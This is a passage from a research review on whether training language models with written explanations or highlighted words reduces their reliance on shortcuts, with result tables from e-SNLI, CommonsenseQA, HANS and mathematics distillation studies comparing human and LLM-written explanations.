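Ross and colleagues trained two sizes each of BART, T5 and GPT-2, with 140 to 774 million parameters. For NLI, they used between 1,000 and 100,000 SNLI pairs with explanations from e-SNLI. For commonsense questions, they used up to 7,598 CommonsenseQA items with explanations from ECQA, which are also human-written. Each explanation came after the answer. They also included a copy of every example with only the answer, because early trials without these copies gave worse results. They repeated each NLI setting with five random seeds and each commonsense setting with ten, training over 700 models in total.

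The table gives NLI results for four of the models after training on 1,000 pairs. The main number is the percent accuracy with labels only, and the change from adding explanations is in brackets. "Edited pairs" are Kaushik and colleagues' minimally changed pairs, and "hypothesis-only failures" are the test items that Gururangan and colleagues' simple classifier got wrong. In the last column, a negative change is an improvement.

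| Model | Ordinary test | Edited pairs | HANS | Hypothesis-only failures | Hard subset | Gap between easy and hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 75.4 (+0.2) | 57.9 (+1.0) | 51.3 (+1.0) | 59.8 (−0.2) | 56.9 (+1.4) | 25.4 (−2.7) |
| BART-large | 84.6 (+1.1) | 71.2 (+1.8) | 50.2 (+0.4) | 73.7 (+1.6) | 73.8 (+2.0) | 14.7 (−2.0) |
| GPT-2-medium | 66.4 (+1.1) | 48.8 (+0.8) | 52.7 (+1.4) | 48.7 (+0.6) | 47.6 (+3.6) | 33.4 (−3.9) |
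| T5-large | 84.0 (+0.3) | 71.1 (+0.6) | 51.5 (−1.1) | 74.3 (−0.1) | 75.5 (−0.4) | 10.5 (+2.1) |

BART-large improved on every measure, but only by a point or two. GPT-2-medium gained 3.6 points on the hard subset, but the standard error is 2.2 points, so the gain could easily be noise. Explanations barely changed the scores on HANS, where all four models stayed close to 50%, the score a model would get by applying the word-overlap rule to every pair.

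With more training data, explanations began to lower the accuracy of BART-base and both GPT-2 models on the two kinds of hard items and widen the gap between easy and hard items. BART-base also did worse on HANS. BART-large avoided these losses. Both T5 models did worse on HANS with explanations at every amount of data, although T5-large's gap between easy and hard items narrowed with at least 5,000 training pairs.

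The results for commonsense questions were more mixed. BART-large and GPT-2-large generally improved, while the other four models tended to do worse when trained on all 7,598 questions. Even with little data, most gains on the hard subset were about as large as their standard errors, and Ross and colleagues concluded that explanations did not notably improve robustness on this task. One reason may be that the models had fewer shortcuts to avoid. A search of the training data found 3,496 suspect features in SNLI and only 43 in CommonsenseQA.

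Training on explanations could change a model's score on hard items simply by making it better or worse at the task in general. Ross and colleagues checked this by correlating the changes in ordinary accuracy with the changes in each robustness measure. Some of these correlations were only about 0.5, so general ability explains only part of the effect. Changes in the robustness measures weren't always strongly correlated with each other either. The correlation between the changes on HANS and on the edited pairs was 0.27, so a gain on one challenge set is weak evidence of a gain on another.

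### Planted shortcuts

Ludan and colleagues used four tasks with two possible answers each. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, and in CREAK it decides whether a statement is true. In ComVE, it chooses which of two sentences makes more sense, and in SBIC, the collection of social media posts, it decides whether a post is offensive.

They planted four cues in each task: an input longer than the median, a first verb in the present tense, a first noun in the plural, and membership in an "embedding cluster". For the last cue, a program turns each text into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning and sorts the texts into two groups. A person would have trouble noticing this cue. They built each skewed training set of 1,000 examples the same way as the username set, and put the explanation before the answer.

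These are the e-SNLI results for Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters. Accuracy is in percent, and the correlation is between the model's answers and the cue:

| Cue in training | Accuracy, labels only | Accuracy, explanations | Correlation, labels only | Correlation, explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6 | 89.2 | | |
| Length | 69.8 | 76.2 | 0.467 | 0.291 |
| Present tense | 76.0 | 86.6 | 0.336 | 0.055 |
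| Embedding cluster | 70.6 | 89.2 | 0.595 | 0.147 |
| Plural noun | 69.0 | 85.4 | 0.578 | 0.221 |
| Average of the four cues | 71.4 | 84.4 | 0.494 | 0.179 |

The cues lowered accuracy by an average of 20.3 points when the model was trained only on labels, and by 4.9 points when it was trained with explanations. Explanations therefore reduced the drop by 15.4 points. Accuracy with the cues present rose by slightly less, 13.0 points (from 71.4% to 84.4%), because the model trained with explanations was 2.4 points less accurate without cues.

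The average correlation between the model's answers and the cue fell from 0.494 to 0.179. If half the test pairs have the cue and the model answers "entailment" for half of them, a correlation of 0.494 means that its answer matches the cue in about 75% of pairs, and 0.179 means about 59%. No relationship would give 50%. The accuracy drop also shrank, and together these results are good evidence that the model relied less on the cues.

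The benefit varied by task:

| Task | Accuracy drop, labels only | Accuracy drop, explanations | Correlation, labels only | Correlation, explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 5.1 | 3.9 | 0.140 | 0.095 |
| CREAK | 15.1 | 6.0 | 0.540 | 0.232 |
| e-SNLI | 20.3 | 4.9 | 0.494 | 0.179 |
| SBIC | 11.2 | 4.7 | 0.363 | 0.161 |

The last SBIC figure is doubtful because the four values that Ludan and colleagues list for the separate cues average 0.287, not 0.161. An average of 0.287 is still an improvement, but a much smaller one.

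On ComVE, the model hardly used the cues even when trained only on labels, so explanations could do little to reduce its reliance on them. Across the results, the label-only model's correlation with the cue averaged 0.470 where explanations raised accuracy and 0.128 where they lowered it. Explanations seem to have a small drawback that is outweighed only when the model would otherwise rely heavily on a shortcut.

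Ludan and colleagues also planted one cue specific to each dataset. In e-SNLI, this was a word such as "woman" or "girl" in the premise. Training on labels alone gave a correlation with this cue of 0.684 and an accuracy of 55.8%. Adding explanations lowered the correlation to 0.080 and raised accuracy to 86.6%. The exception, as described earlier, was the username cue in SBIC, where the correlation stayed above 0.9 even with explanations. Ludan and colleagues suggest that this cue was especially easy to learn because the model only had to detect a single "@".

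Differences of a few points are weak evidence here because the paper gives no error margins. For example, GPT-3 trained on labels with the cluster cue scored 70.6% in the main e-SNLI results but 61.4% in a later experiment with nominally the same setting. The gap between training with and without explanations was about 18 points both times, which is more reassuring.

### Smaller models gained less

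Ludan and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller models, including three from outside the GPT-3 family: BART-base, T5-base and OPT-1.3B (an open model from Meta). The table shows accuracy on e-SNLI, in percent. The "cue" columns are averages over the four planted cues.

| Model | Parameters | No cue, labels only | No cue, explanations | Cue, labels only | Cue, explanations | Correlation, labels only | Correlation, explanations |
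|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 110 million | 85.6 | 46.2 | 55.0 | 44.1 | 0.791 | 0.411 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 86.6 | 55.6 | 68.2 | 45.2 | 0.505 | 0.248 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.3 billion | 86.8 | 72.7 | 63.9 | 59.6 | 0.568 | 0.363 |
| GPT-3 Ada | 2.7 billion | 88.0 | 76.4 | 59.1 | 62.7 | 0.754 | 0.599 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 6.7 billion | 90.4 | 86.0 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 0.639 | 0.496 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 13 billion | 91.4 | 88.2 | 70.0 | 80.7 | 0.546 | 0.228 |
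| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 91.6 | 89.2 | 71.4 | 84.4 | 0.494 | 0.179 |

Training on explanations lowered the correlation between predictions and the cue in all seven models. But the three smallest, including BART-base, were also less accurate when trained on explanations than on labels alone, even though the label-only versions had learned the shortcut.

The lower correlation in BART-base and T5-base is also weaker evidence of less reliance on the cue than it seems, because their accuracy with explanations was below 50%. A model whose answers are close to random will have a low correlation with everything, including the cue. On SBIC, where both models' average accuracy stayed above 50%, explanations raised the average correlation with the cues from 0.263 to 0.343 for T5-base and from 0.343 to 0.406 for BART-base.

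Ludan and colleagues think small models do badly because they struggle to write good explanations. Each training step also has to improve both the explanation and the answer, which is harder for a model with few parameters. Training on explanations raised accuracy under a planted cue by an average of 1.8 points for Ada and 6.9 for Davinci across all tasks and cues. Curie got 95% of Davinci's gain with less than a tenth of its parameters.

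Many student models today have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, about the range where the e-SNLI results change from a loss to a small gain. However, those results come from models from 2019 to 2022. A current model with 3 billion parameters writes much better text than Ada did, so the size at which explanations start to help has probably fallen.

### Weaker cues

Because a cue that matches the label in every example is an extreme case, Ludan and colleagues varied the strength of the cluster cue on e-SNLI, again with Davinci. They measured strength as the correlation between the cue and the correct label in the training set. If half the examples have the cue, a strength of 0.8 means that the cue and the label disagree in 100 of 1,000 examples, and 0.6 means that they disagree in 200.

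| Cue strength | 1,000 examples, labels only | 1,000 examples, explanations | Difference | 4,000 examples, labels only | 4,000 examples, explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 91.4 | 86.8 | −4.6 | 94.4 | 89.8 | −4.6 |
| 0.6 | 85.8 | 82.8 | −3.0 | 90.8 | 90.6 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | 84.2 | 87.0 | +2.8 | 88.4 | 89.8 | +1.4 |
| 0.9 | 81.0 | 86.8 | +5.8 | 83.2 | 91.0 | +7.8 |
| 1.0 | 61.4 | 79.8 | +18.4 | 58.8 | 87.6 | +28.8 |

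Explanations lowered accuracy when the cue was weak and started to help at a strength of about 0.8. At a strength of 0.2, the model trained with explanations had a slightly higher correlation with the cue than the label-only model (0.097 compared with 0.044). The label-only model's accuracy fell most, from 81.0% to 61.4%, when the number of examples contradicting the cue went from 50 to none, so a small number of counterexamples prevented much of the loss.

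### Why did the two experiments disagree?

The best-supported reason is the strength of the shortcuts. When Ludan and colleagues weakened the cue and changed nothing else, explanations went from helping GPT-3 to hurting it. Most shortcuts in SNLI are weak. For example, the word "nobody" nearly always goes with contradiction, but few hypotheses contain it, so its correlation with the label across the dataset is small. SNLI has thousands of such features, and no experiment has planted many weak cues together, so the experiments only approximate the data Ross and colleagues used.

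The strength of the cue also helps explain why more data had opposite effects. With a perfect cue, extra examples never contradict the shortcut, so they only reinforce it. When the ComVE training set grew from 1,000 to 4,000 examples with the present-tense cue, the label-only model's score fell from 93.6% to 81.6%, while the score of the model trained with explanations rose from 89.4% to 94.8%. In natural data, extra examples include counterexamples, which can teach a model much of what an explanation would have. In the table above, 4,000 examples improved the label-only model at every cue strength except 1.0. Set size was not the only difference, however, because GPT-3 went through the larger sets once at a higher learning rate and through the smaller sets four times.

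This accounts for explanations becoming unnecessary as data grows, but not for the harm that Ross and colleagues found. The extra work of learning to write explanations may cause that harm, as Ludan and colleagues suggest it does when the cue has little influence, but neither experiment tests this.

Model size probably matters too. Both teams found that within a model family, larger models usually benefited more from explanations, and all of Ross and colleagues' models were smaller than OPT-1.3B. But size can't be the only reason for the disagreement, because explanations also lowered Davinci's accuracy when the cue was weak.

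The effect of the order of explanation and answer is harder to judge. Only Ludan and colleagues' models wrote the explanation first, so it could direct them to the right features or mislead them, depending on its quality. Both experiments include BART-base with about 1,000 NLI examples and no planted cue. Adding explanations raised its accuracy by 0.2 points when they came after the answer and lowered it by 39.4 points when they came before.

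The order may explain much of that difference, but the training also differed. Ludan and colleagues trained BART-base for four passes through the data, while Ross and colleagues trained for up to 50 and included the answer-only copies. Neither team tried both orders on a test of shortcuts, so we don't know whether Ross and colleagues' larger models would have become more robust with the explanation first.

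Both experiments used explanations written by people, but Ludan and colleagues also got most of the same benefit with explanations written by GPT-3. Both teams tried mismatched explanations, which generally worked less well than the originals.

### Training with highlighted words

Another approach is to show the model which words matter. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, did this by training a model's attention weights, which control how much information a network takes from each word. In one of their examples, a wet brown dog swims towards the camera in the premise, and a dog is sleeping in his bed in the hypothesis. The human explanation is "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims." The important words are therefore "dog" and "swims" in the premise and "dog" and "sleeping" in the hypothesis. Each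 gets a target weight of 1/4, and all other words get 0. The loss is

L = L_NLI + (λ/H) · Σₕ Σᵢ (aₕᵢ − dᵢ)²,

where dᵢ is the target for word i, aₕᵢ is the weight that attention head h gives it, H is the number of heads being trained, and λ sets the importance of matching the targets. A head is one of several parallel attention mechanisms in a layer, and training three heads in the top layer worked best. The model doesn't write anything, so this method avoids the cost of learning to produce explanations.

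Stacey and colleagues trained BERT on all of SNLI, about 550,000 pairs, and averaged the results over 25 random seeds. Accuracy rose from 79.4% to 80.2% on the items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, and from 56.8% to 58.4% on HANS. When they shuffled the target weights among the words, accuracy on the hard items fell to 78.8%, so the gain depended on which words got the weight. These gains were small, but they came with plentiful data, where written explanations mostly hurt Ross and colleagues' models. Accuracy did not improve on ANLI, a set of pairs that people wrote to fool models.

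Attention weights that match human highlights don't prove that the model relies on the highlighted words. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained models to judge the sentiment of film reviews and rewarded them for putting top-layer attention on the words people had highlighted as important. They then measured each word's influence with other methods that the training had not targeted. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the human highlights, the score for the attention weights rose from 35.6 to 78.6, while the score for one of the other measures went from 58.5 to 58.4. The top layer had apparently learned to attend to the highlighted words while lower layers continued to use other words.

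Training on highlights still improved results on other review collections slightly, for example from 91.0 to 93.1 on one set of film reviews (measured by F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms). When Ferreira and colleagues forced models to rely on the highlighted words throughout the network, performance on the other collections got worse, so the earlier gains probably didn't come from greater reliance on those words. Stacey and colleagues' results on HANS and the hard items still hold because they measure answers, but the changes in attention they found are weak evidence about the reasons behind those answers.

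More recent results depend heavily on the model. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained the attention of four small language models, with 110 to 160 million parameters, on 14 versions of six datasets. Only 10 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset version passed their test for consistent improvement across random seeds, and five of those used BERT. Highlights helped most when BERT had to recognise arguments about topics absent from its training data. They raised its F1 score by 14% on those topics, compared with 1% on familiar ones. A model that had memorised the vocabulary of certain topics would do badly on new ones, so this result suggests that highlights made BERT rely less on that shortcut.

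*Machine Learning from Explanations* tested highlights on images. It trained networks to distinguish foxes with triangular heads from cats with round heads, then checked whether they had learned the intended rule by having them classify plain triangles and circles. With 50 training images, accuracy was 58.7% for networks trained only on labels and 77.2% for those also shown the relevant part of the head highlighted. With 1,000 images, the figures were 84.6% and 91.6%. The benefit shrank as data grew, as in Ross and colleagues' experiment, but highlighting did not reduce accuracy. The method alternates between training on labels and training on highlights because the two goals can conflict when trained together.

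### Tests since 2025

Very few recent studies have tested whether small language models trained on written rationales rely less on shortcuts. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated Ludan and colleagues' comparison using current student models, or using the long chains of thought that many of them now learn from. Xie and colleagues' CoPeD is designed to reduce shortcuts between question and answer, but its tests measure accuracy on other benchmarks and don't isolate any particular shortcut.

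*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the broadest recent comparison of training with and without rationales, measures ordinary accuracy. The team trained LLaMA2-7B on 18 datasets, with up to 20,000 examples from each. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and the team kept those that passed the answer check. Training with rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks but raised it by more than 40% on all four sets of mathematics problems. Harder tasks generally benefited more.

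These results suggest that the drop in accuracy Ludan and colleagues saw without a planted cue is common in larger students too. But they don't show whether the students rely less on shortcuts. Accuracy on an ordinary test, where the shortcut still works, can fall either because a student has stopped using the shortcut or because it has become worse at the task.

The closest recent evidence comes from *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), which studied models trained on artificial arithmetic problems with written steps. A few special values in the questions were directly associated with the answer, and throughout training the models skipped steps more often on problems with those values. Training on written steps therefore didn't stop the models from taking the shortcut. But the experiment had no matching model trained on answers alone, so we can't tell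 whether the written steps made the models rely on it less.

Researchers still plant cues to study other kinds of training. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares ordinary fine-tuning with two methods that learn from preferences between answers, with cues planted in 10% or 90% of the data. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) plants biased answer options in tests of models that reason in internal vectors instead of text. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) adds irrelevant tags such as "[REFERENCE]" to questions to test whether AI agents learn to call a search tool whenever they see one. The same designs would work for student models trained on rationales.

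## Do explanations written by an LLM teach as well as those written by people?

For mathematics and programming, explanations from LLMs now usually teach a student model better than human ones. For short explanations of classification tasks, the answer depends on whether researchers measure which explanations people prefer to read, how accurate the student model becomes, or how much it still relies on a shortcut.

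### Flaws in the human explanations

Most of these comparisons use human explanations written by crowd workers, which set a low standard. As described earlier, about one in ten e-SNLI explanations contains an error, and many follow templates that reveal the label. The two collections of human explanations for CommonsenseQA, CoS-E and ECQA, also have faults.

Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, sorted 1,221 CoS-E explanations by hand and found that 88% added no background knowledge to the question. One worker, asked to explain why a person would like a large house, wrote only "This word is most relevant". About half of the explanations that added no knowledge also leaked the answer. Only 59 explanations added knowledge without leaking the answer.

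ECQA is a later and more careful dataset than CoS-E. In a sample of 120 questions, raters found useful background knowledge in 86% of ECQA's explanations, compared with 30% of CoS-E's. However, 83% of the ECQA explanations leaked the answer. ECQA explanations also always discuss the correct option first, so a model can use the order as a shortcut. Sun and colleagues trained a small T5 model to read an explanation and then choose an answer, with explanations for 5% of the training questions. It got 93.9% right when the sentences in the test explanations kept their original order, but 76.7% when they were shuffled.

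### Which explanations do readers prefer?

Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, had crowd workers compare explanations from GPT-3 with the human ones in each dataset. They used 250 items per dataset and collected three judgments on each. GPT-3 was answer-conditioned, so it saw the correct answer before explaining it. In the first round, the examples in its prompt came from the crowdsourced datasets. In the second, the researchers replaced them with 115 explanations that they had written carefully themselves. The figures are percentages of judgments:

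| Dataset | Examples in GPT-3's prompt | Preferred human | Tie | Preferred GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | Crowd workers' | 20.3 | 34.9 | 44.8 |
| CoS-E | Researchers' | 7.2 | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| ECQA | Crowd workers' | 52.7 | 12.9 | 34.4 |
| ECQA | Researchers' | 44.5 | 9.7 | 45.7 |
| e-SNLI | Crowd workers' | 63.6 | 11.6 | 24.8 |
| e-SNLI | Researchers' | 49.6 | 9.7 | 40.7 |

GPT-3's explanations easily beat those in CoS-E, but this mostly reflects the poor quality of CoS-E. With better examples in its prompt, GPT-3 matched ECQA and came close to e-SNLI. Better examples helped partly because GPT-3 copied the faults in its prompt. With CoS-E examples, it even reproduced a recurring misspelled phrase about rivers that "flow trough" valleys. The judges often disagreed with each other, so small differences in the table mean little.

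Other workers rated separate qualities of each explanation. GPT-3's explanations were more grammatical than the human ones but contained less new information than those in ECQA and e-SNLI. On a scale with a maximum of 1, they averaged 0.1 for new information, compared with 0.6 for ECQA. Acceptability ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with grammar but only 0.05 with new information. A student model may need the new information more than the grammar, so raters' approval is an uncertain guide to which explanations will teach it well. Wiegreffe and colleagues nevertheless used such judgments to train a filter for GPT-3's explanations.

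Later work also found that the explanations people prefer are not always the ones that help a model most. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked four people to rate 100 explanations from ChatGPT and 100 from humans, and three of them preferred ChatGPT's. The researchers also added explanations to the prompts of five LLMs, without training the models, and tested them on NLI and recognising paraphrases. Explanations that ChatGPT wrote without human examples led to lower average accuracy than human ones for four LLMs and about the same for the fifth.

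ChatGPT's explanations helped Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters, less than human ones did, partly because of their length. Mistral's average accuracy was 46.4% with the original ChatGPT explanations, 53.5% with human ones, and 56.2% when the team asked ChatGPT for shorter ones. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) reports that the long chains of thought that worked best for training student models were the ones users found least interpretable.

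With a good prompt, GPT-3 could already write explanations in 2021 that competed with good crowdworker explanations on preference. Current LLMs write much better text, so people would probably prefer their explanations more often, but that would not show that the explanations teach better.

### Which explanations help a model that reads them?

*Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) used 840 pairs from e-SNLI and 750 health claims from HealthFC, which medical experts had marked as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. Four LLMs wrote one-sentence explanations, with and without human examples in the prompt.

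The team then trained four encoder classifiers, which read a text and pick a label but don't write anything. They were BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ModernBERT. The table shows the average gain in accuracy over having no explanations, in percentage points, using the better of the two prompts for each LLM:

| Source of explanations | e-SNLI | HealthFC |
|---|---|---|
| People | +29.0 | +2.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | +19.4 | +4.6 |
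| Llama3-70B | +14.2 | +7.0 |
| Mixtral | +11.9 | +5.6 |
| Gemma2-9B | +8.7 | +3.9 |

On both datasets, LLM explanations gave better results than no explanations. On e-SNLI, the best LLM explanations still scored about 10 points below human ones. On HealthFC, explanations from all four LLMs scored higher than human ones, but only by 1 to 4 points, and each lead is smaller than its standard deviation.

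However, the classifiers received an explanation with every test item as well as every training item. The experiment therefore measures how much an explanation helps a model that receives it as input. A student normally has to answer new questions without an explanation, and the experiment doesn't show what the classifiers would have retained from their training in that case.

Sun and colleagues' T5 model scored 57.0% on CommonsenseQA when trained on answers alone. When they trained it with an ECQA explanation for every question, it scored about 97% on test questions that came with explanations, but 38.1% on the same questions without them. It had learned to take the answer from the explanation and had become worse at answering questions without one.

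Leakage is also a serious problem when the classifier reads explanations at test time. The LLMs in Dhaini and colleagues' experiment were given the correct label but told not to hint at it. The e-SNLI workers also saw the label, and, as described earlier, a classifier can nearly always guess it from their explanations alone, without the two sentences. Human explanations may therefore have done better on e-SNLI largely because they reveal the label more clearly, rather than because they give better reasons.

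The LLMs didn't always follow the instruction either. For a claim that masks reduce coronavirus infections, Llama3 wrote that the claim "is supported by the evidence", which is nearly the name of the correct label. According to the more cautious human explanation, infections seem to fall when many people wear masks, but nobody can quantify the effect precisely. If this example is typical, the LLMs may have done better on HealthFC partly because they stated the verdict more plainly.

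Dhaini and colleagues also gave the explanations to three LLMs that they did not train. On e-SNLI, human explanations raised these models' accuracy by about 15 points, while LLM explanations lowered it by 7 to 16. On HealthFC, human explanations lowered accuracy by about 9 points. Whether an explanation helps evidently depends on the model and the task as well as who wrote it.

An older, similar comparison also favoured human explanations. Sun and colleagues trained a T5 model on ECQA's human explanations, had it write its own explanation for every question, and trained a second T5 model on those. When given human explanations at test time, the second model scored 93.4%, slightly below the 97% scored by the one trained on human explanations. When given T5's explanations at test time, it scored 44.6%, below the 57.0% scored by a model given no explanations in training or at test time.

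T5 generated its explanations without seeing the correct answer, so its explanations could support a wrong option, while the human writers knew the answer. Raters also found that 89% of the human explanations gave away the answer, compared with 64% of T5's. Both differences would favour the human explanations even if their reasons were no better.

To control for leaks, the team tested human explanations on the 59 CoS-E questions whose explanations add knowledge without revealing the answer. The answers-only model got 40.7% of these right. A model trained with explanations for 5% of the training questions got 59.9% right when given the explanations. The added knowledge therefore helps, though the gain is only about 11 questions. The comparison with T5's explanations had no such control. T5 also writes far worse than any current LLM, so its poorer result is weak evidence about explanations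 written today.

### Which explanations help a student that answers alone?

Short explanations written by LLMs seem to teach about as well as those written by people. In the SCOTT experiments described earlier, students trained on ordinary rationales from GPT-NeoX scored within 1.5 points of students trained on human ones on both CommonsenseQA and CREAK, although GPT-NeoX is a weak teacher by current standards.

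For longer solutions to mathematics and programming problems, LLMs do better. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, trained small students on human solutions or on solutions from Gemma-2-27B, keeping only those that passed the answer check. In a third version, Gemma-2-27B paraphrased the human solutions, with instructions to keep them correct and add no new details. GSM8K has school mathematics problems, MATH has competition problems, and MBPP has short programming tasks. The table gives the students' accuracy in percent:

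| Student | Test | Human solutions | LLM solutions | Paraphrased human solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GSM8K | 29 | 38 | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 39 | 58 | |
| Gemma-2-2B | MATH | 17 | 23 | 20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | MATH | 30 | 34 | 37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | MBPP | 22 | 29 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MBPP | 40 | 49 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MBPP | 28 | 47 | 46 |

Students trained on LLM solutions scored higher than those trained on the original human ones in every row. On MATH, Gemma-2-2B scored 17% after training on human solutions, the same as when it was given four worked examples in its prompt instead. The figures are somewhat optimistic because each is the student's highest test score at any point in training. Qwen2.5-1.5B is missing from the mathematics rows because it was already good at these problems and gained little from any of the training.

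Much of the difference seems to come from how the solutions are written. The paraphrases contain the same mathematics as the originals but worked better as training data, and the 9-billion-parameter student learned more from them than from the LLM's own solutions.

One explanation is that student models learn more easily from text that resembles their own. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) measured this resemblance with perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable to the model. Two student models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, had lower perplexity on LLM answers than on human ones. They also performed better when trained on answers from GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 than when trained on human answers.

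Chandra and colleagues give the same explanation, but their figures support it only weakly. Paraphrasing the MATH solutions lowered perplexity by 3%, from 3.996 to 3.873. The paraphrases may also have been clearer or more consistent, which perplexity might not capture.

Explanations written by people can teach a model less well than an LLM's, even when people try hard to write for a model. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, recruited former competitors in mathematics contests to write detailed solutions to 50 problems, and had QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, solve the same problems. The student model, Qwen2.5-32B, solved 19.3% of 256 recent competition problems after training on QwQ's solutions, compared with 5.5% after training on the human solutions.

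The volunteers revised their solutions three times. They added false starts introduced by "But wait...", tried simpler versions of each problem, and tried to show their reasoning in the order it occurred. None of this helped, and the final version gave a score of 4.5%. When an ordinary LLM edited that version, the score rose to as much as 10.0%, which again suggests that how a solution is written matters.

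Du and colleagues noticed that people usually write a solution after they have found it, so they tend to state conclusions before the steps that led to them. A reasoning model writes while it is still searching for the solution. The student model may need examples of this search, although the volunteers' attempts to imitate it failed.

This student has 32 billion parameters, more than most students have. Students with 7 and 14 billion parameters that were trained on QwQ's solutions scored no higher than an ordinary mathematics model, which scored 11.7%, so 50 long solutions may not help a small student much.

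Small models become more accurate at mathematics and code when they train on solutions written by LLMs rather than by people. For short explanations of classification tasks, neither source is clearly better once the small model has to answer on its own.

### Can LLM explanations reproduce disagreement among people?

People often disagree about NLI labels, and an explanation can show why someone chose a less common one. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether LLM explanations could replace human ones in predicting how a large group's labels would be distributed. The study used 341 NLI pairs, each labeled by 100 people. An LLM read each pair along with a few experts' labels and explanations, and estimated the share of people who would choose each label. The researchers then replaced the experts' explanations with LLM-written ones for the same labels.

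The table shows how far the estimates were from the real shares, measured by KL divergence, which is 0 when they match exactly:

| What the LLM read | Llama3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The pair only | 0.259 | 0.265 |
| Human labels and human explanations | 0.238 | 0.187 |
| Human labels and LLM explanations | 0.234 | 0.192 |
| One LLM explanation for each possible label | 0.295 | 0.252 |

LLM explanations worked about as well as human ones when people supplied the labels, but the estimates were clearly worse without human labels. An LLM can write a reason for any label, but that doesn't show how many people would find the reason convincing.

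Some of the improvement over reading the pair alone must come from the human labels. But the explanations mattered too, because the estimates got worse when the team swapped in explanations from unrelated pairs that supported the same labels.

Chen and colleagues also had a person mark which of Llama3's explanations were reasonable. Estimates based on the rejected explanations were slightly closer to the real shares than those based on the approved ones. The rejected explanations varied more, which may help when the aim is to represent many opinions. This was one person's judgment on 100 pairs, but it is another case in which the preferred explanations were not more useful.

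The team then trained BERT and RoBERTa on the estimated shares, without giving them the explanations. On the first round of ANLI, whose pairs people wrote to fool models, RoBERTa's F1 score was 0.411 with shares based on Llama3's explanations and 0.400 with shares based on human ones. On the third round, the scores were 0.319 and 0.344. The two sources were therefore about equal on difficult pairs too, although ANLI doesn't isolate any particular shortcut.

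### Which explanations reduce the use of shortcuts?

Ludan and colleagues ran the most direct test, repeating their planted-cue experiments on CREAK and e-SNLI with explanations written by GPT-3. They started with a pool of ten examples with human-written explanations. Each prompt gave GPT-3 ten explained examples from the pool and a new example with its correct label. GPT-3 wrote an explanation for the new example, and they added the result to the pool. They repeated this until every training example had an explanation, then trained GPT-3 on its own explanations and had it answer the test questions on its own.

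The table compares both kinds of explanation with training on labels only, averaged over the four planted cues. Accuracy is in percentage points, and the correlation is between the model's answers and the cue:

| Task | Gain in accuracy, human explanations | Gain in accuracy, GPT-3 explanations | Fall in correlation, human explanations | Fall in correlation, GPT-3 explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
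| CREAK | 10.0 | 8.3 | 0.308 | 0.347 |
| e-SNLI | 13.1 | 10.1 | 0.316 | 0.223 |

GPT-3's explanations raised accuracy about 80% as much as human ones did. On CREAK, they reduced the model's reliance on the cues slightly more than human explanations did. On e-SNLI, they reduced it less, leaving a correlation of 0.271 between the cues and the model's predictions, compared with 0.179 for human explanations. These differences could be noise, since nominally identical runs in the paper differ by almost 10 points in accuracy.

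In this experiment, the teacher and the student were the same model, which has 175 billion parameters and learned to avoid a shortcut from its own explanations. The experiment doesn't show that a small student would learn this from a larger teacher, and the smaller models in the main experiments gained less even from human explanations.

He and colleagues provide some evidence from natural shortcuts. They put eight e-SNLI examples in each prompt and tested the five LLMs on HANS, the set of pairs in which word overlap is misleading. These are the accuracies in percent:

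| Model | No explanations | Human explanations | ChatGPT, without human examples | ChatGPT, with human examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 54.0 | 56.0 | 51.8 | 58.2 |
| Zephyr 7B | 71.0 | 64.3 | 72.7 | 77.4 |
| Vicuna 30B | 69.4 | 62.9 | 61.4 | 74.5 |
| Llama2 70B | 65.7 | 65.2 | 64.0 | 73.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.4 | 71.0 | 71.6 | 76.0 |

Human-written explanations lowered accuracy in four of the five models. ChatGPT's explanations raised it in all five, but only when ChatGPT was first given three human-written examples.

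The faults in e-SNLI may have caused the poor results with human explanations. On another test set, Zephyr had to compare "None of them supported her" with "One of them supported her". With human explanations in its prompt, it wrote, "If none of them supported her, then one of them did not support her." This copies the two sentences into a template, much as the e-SNLI workers did, and gives no reason for the label. With ChatGPT's explanations instead, it correctly identified the contradiction.

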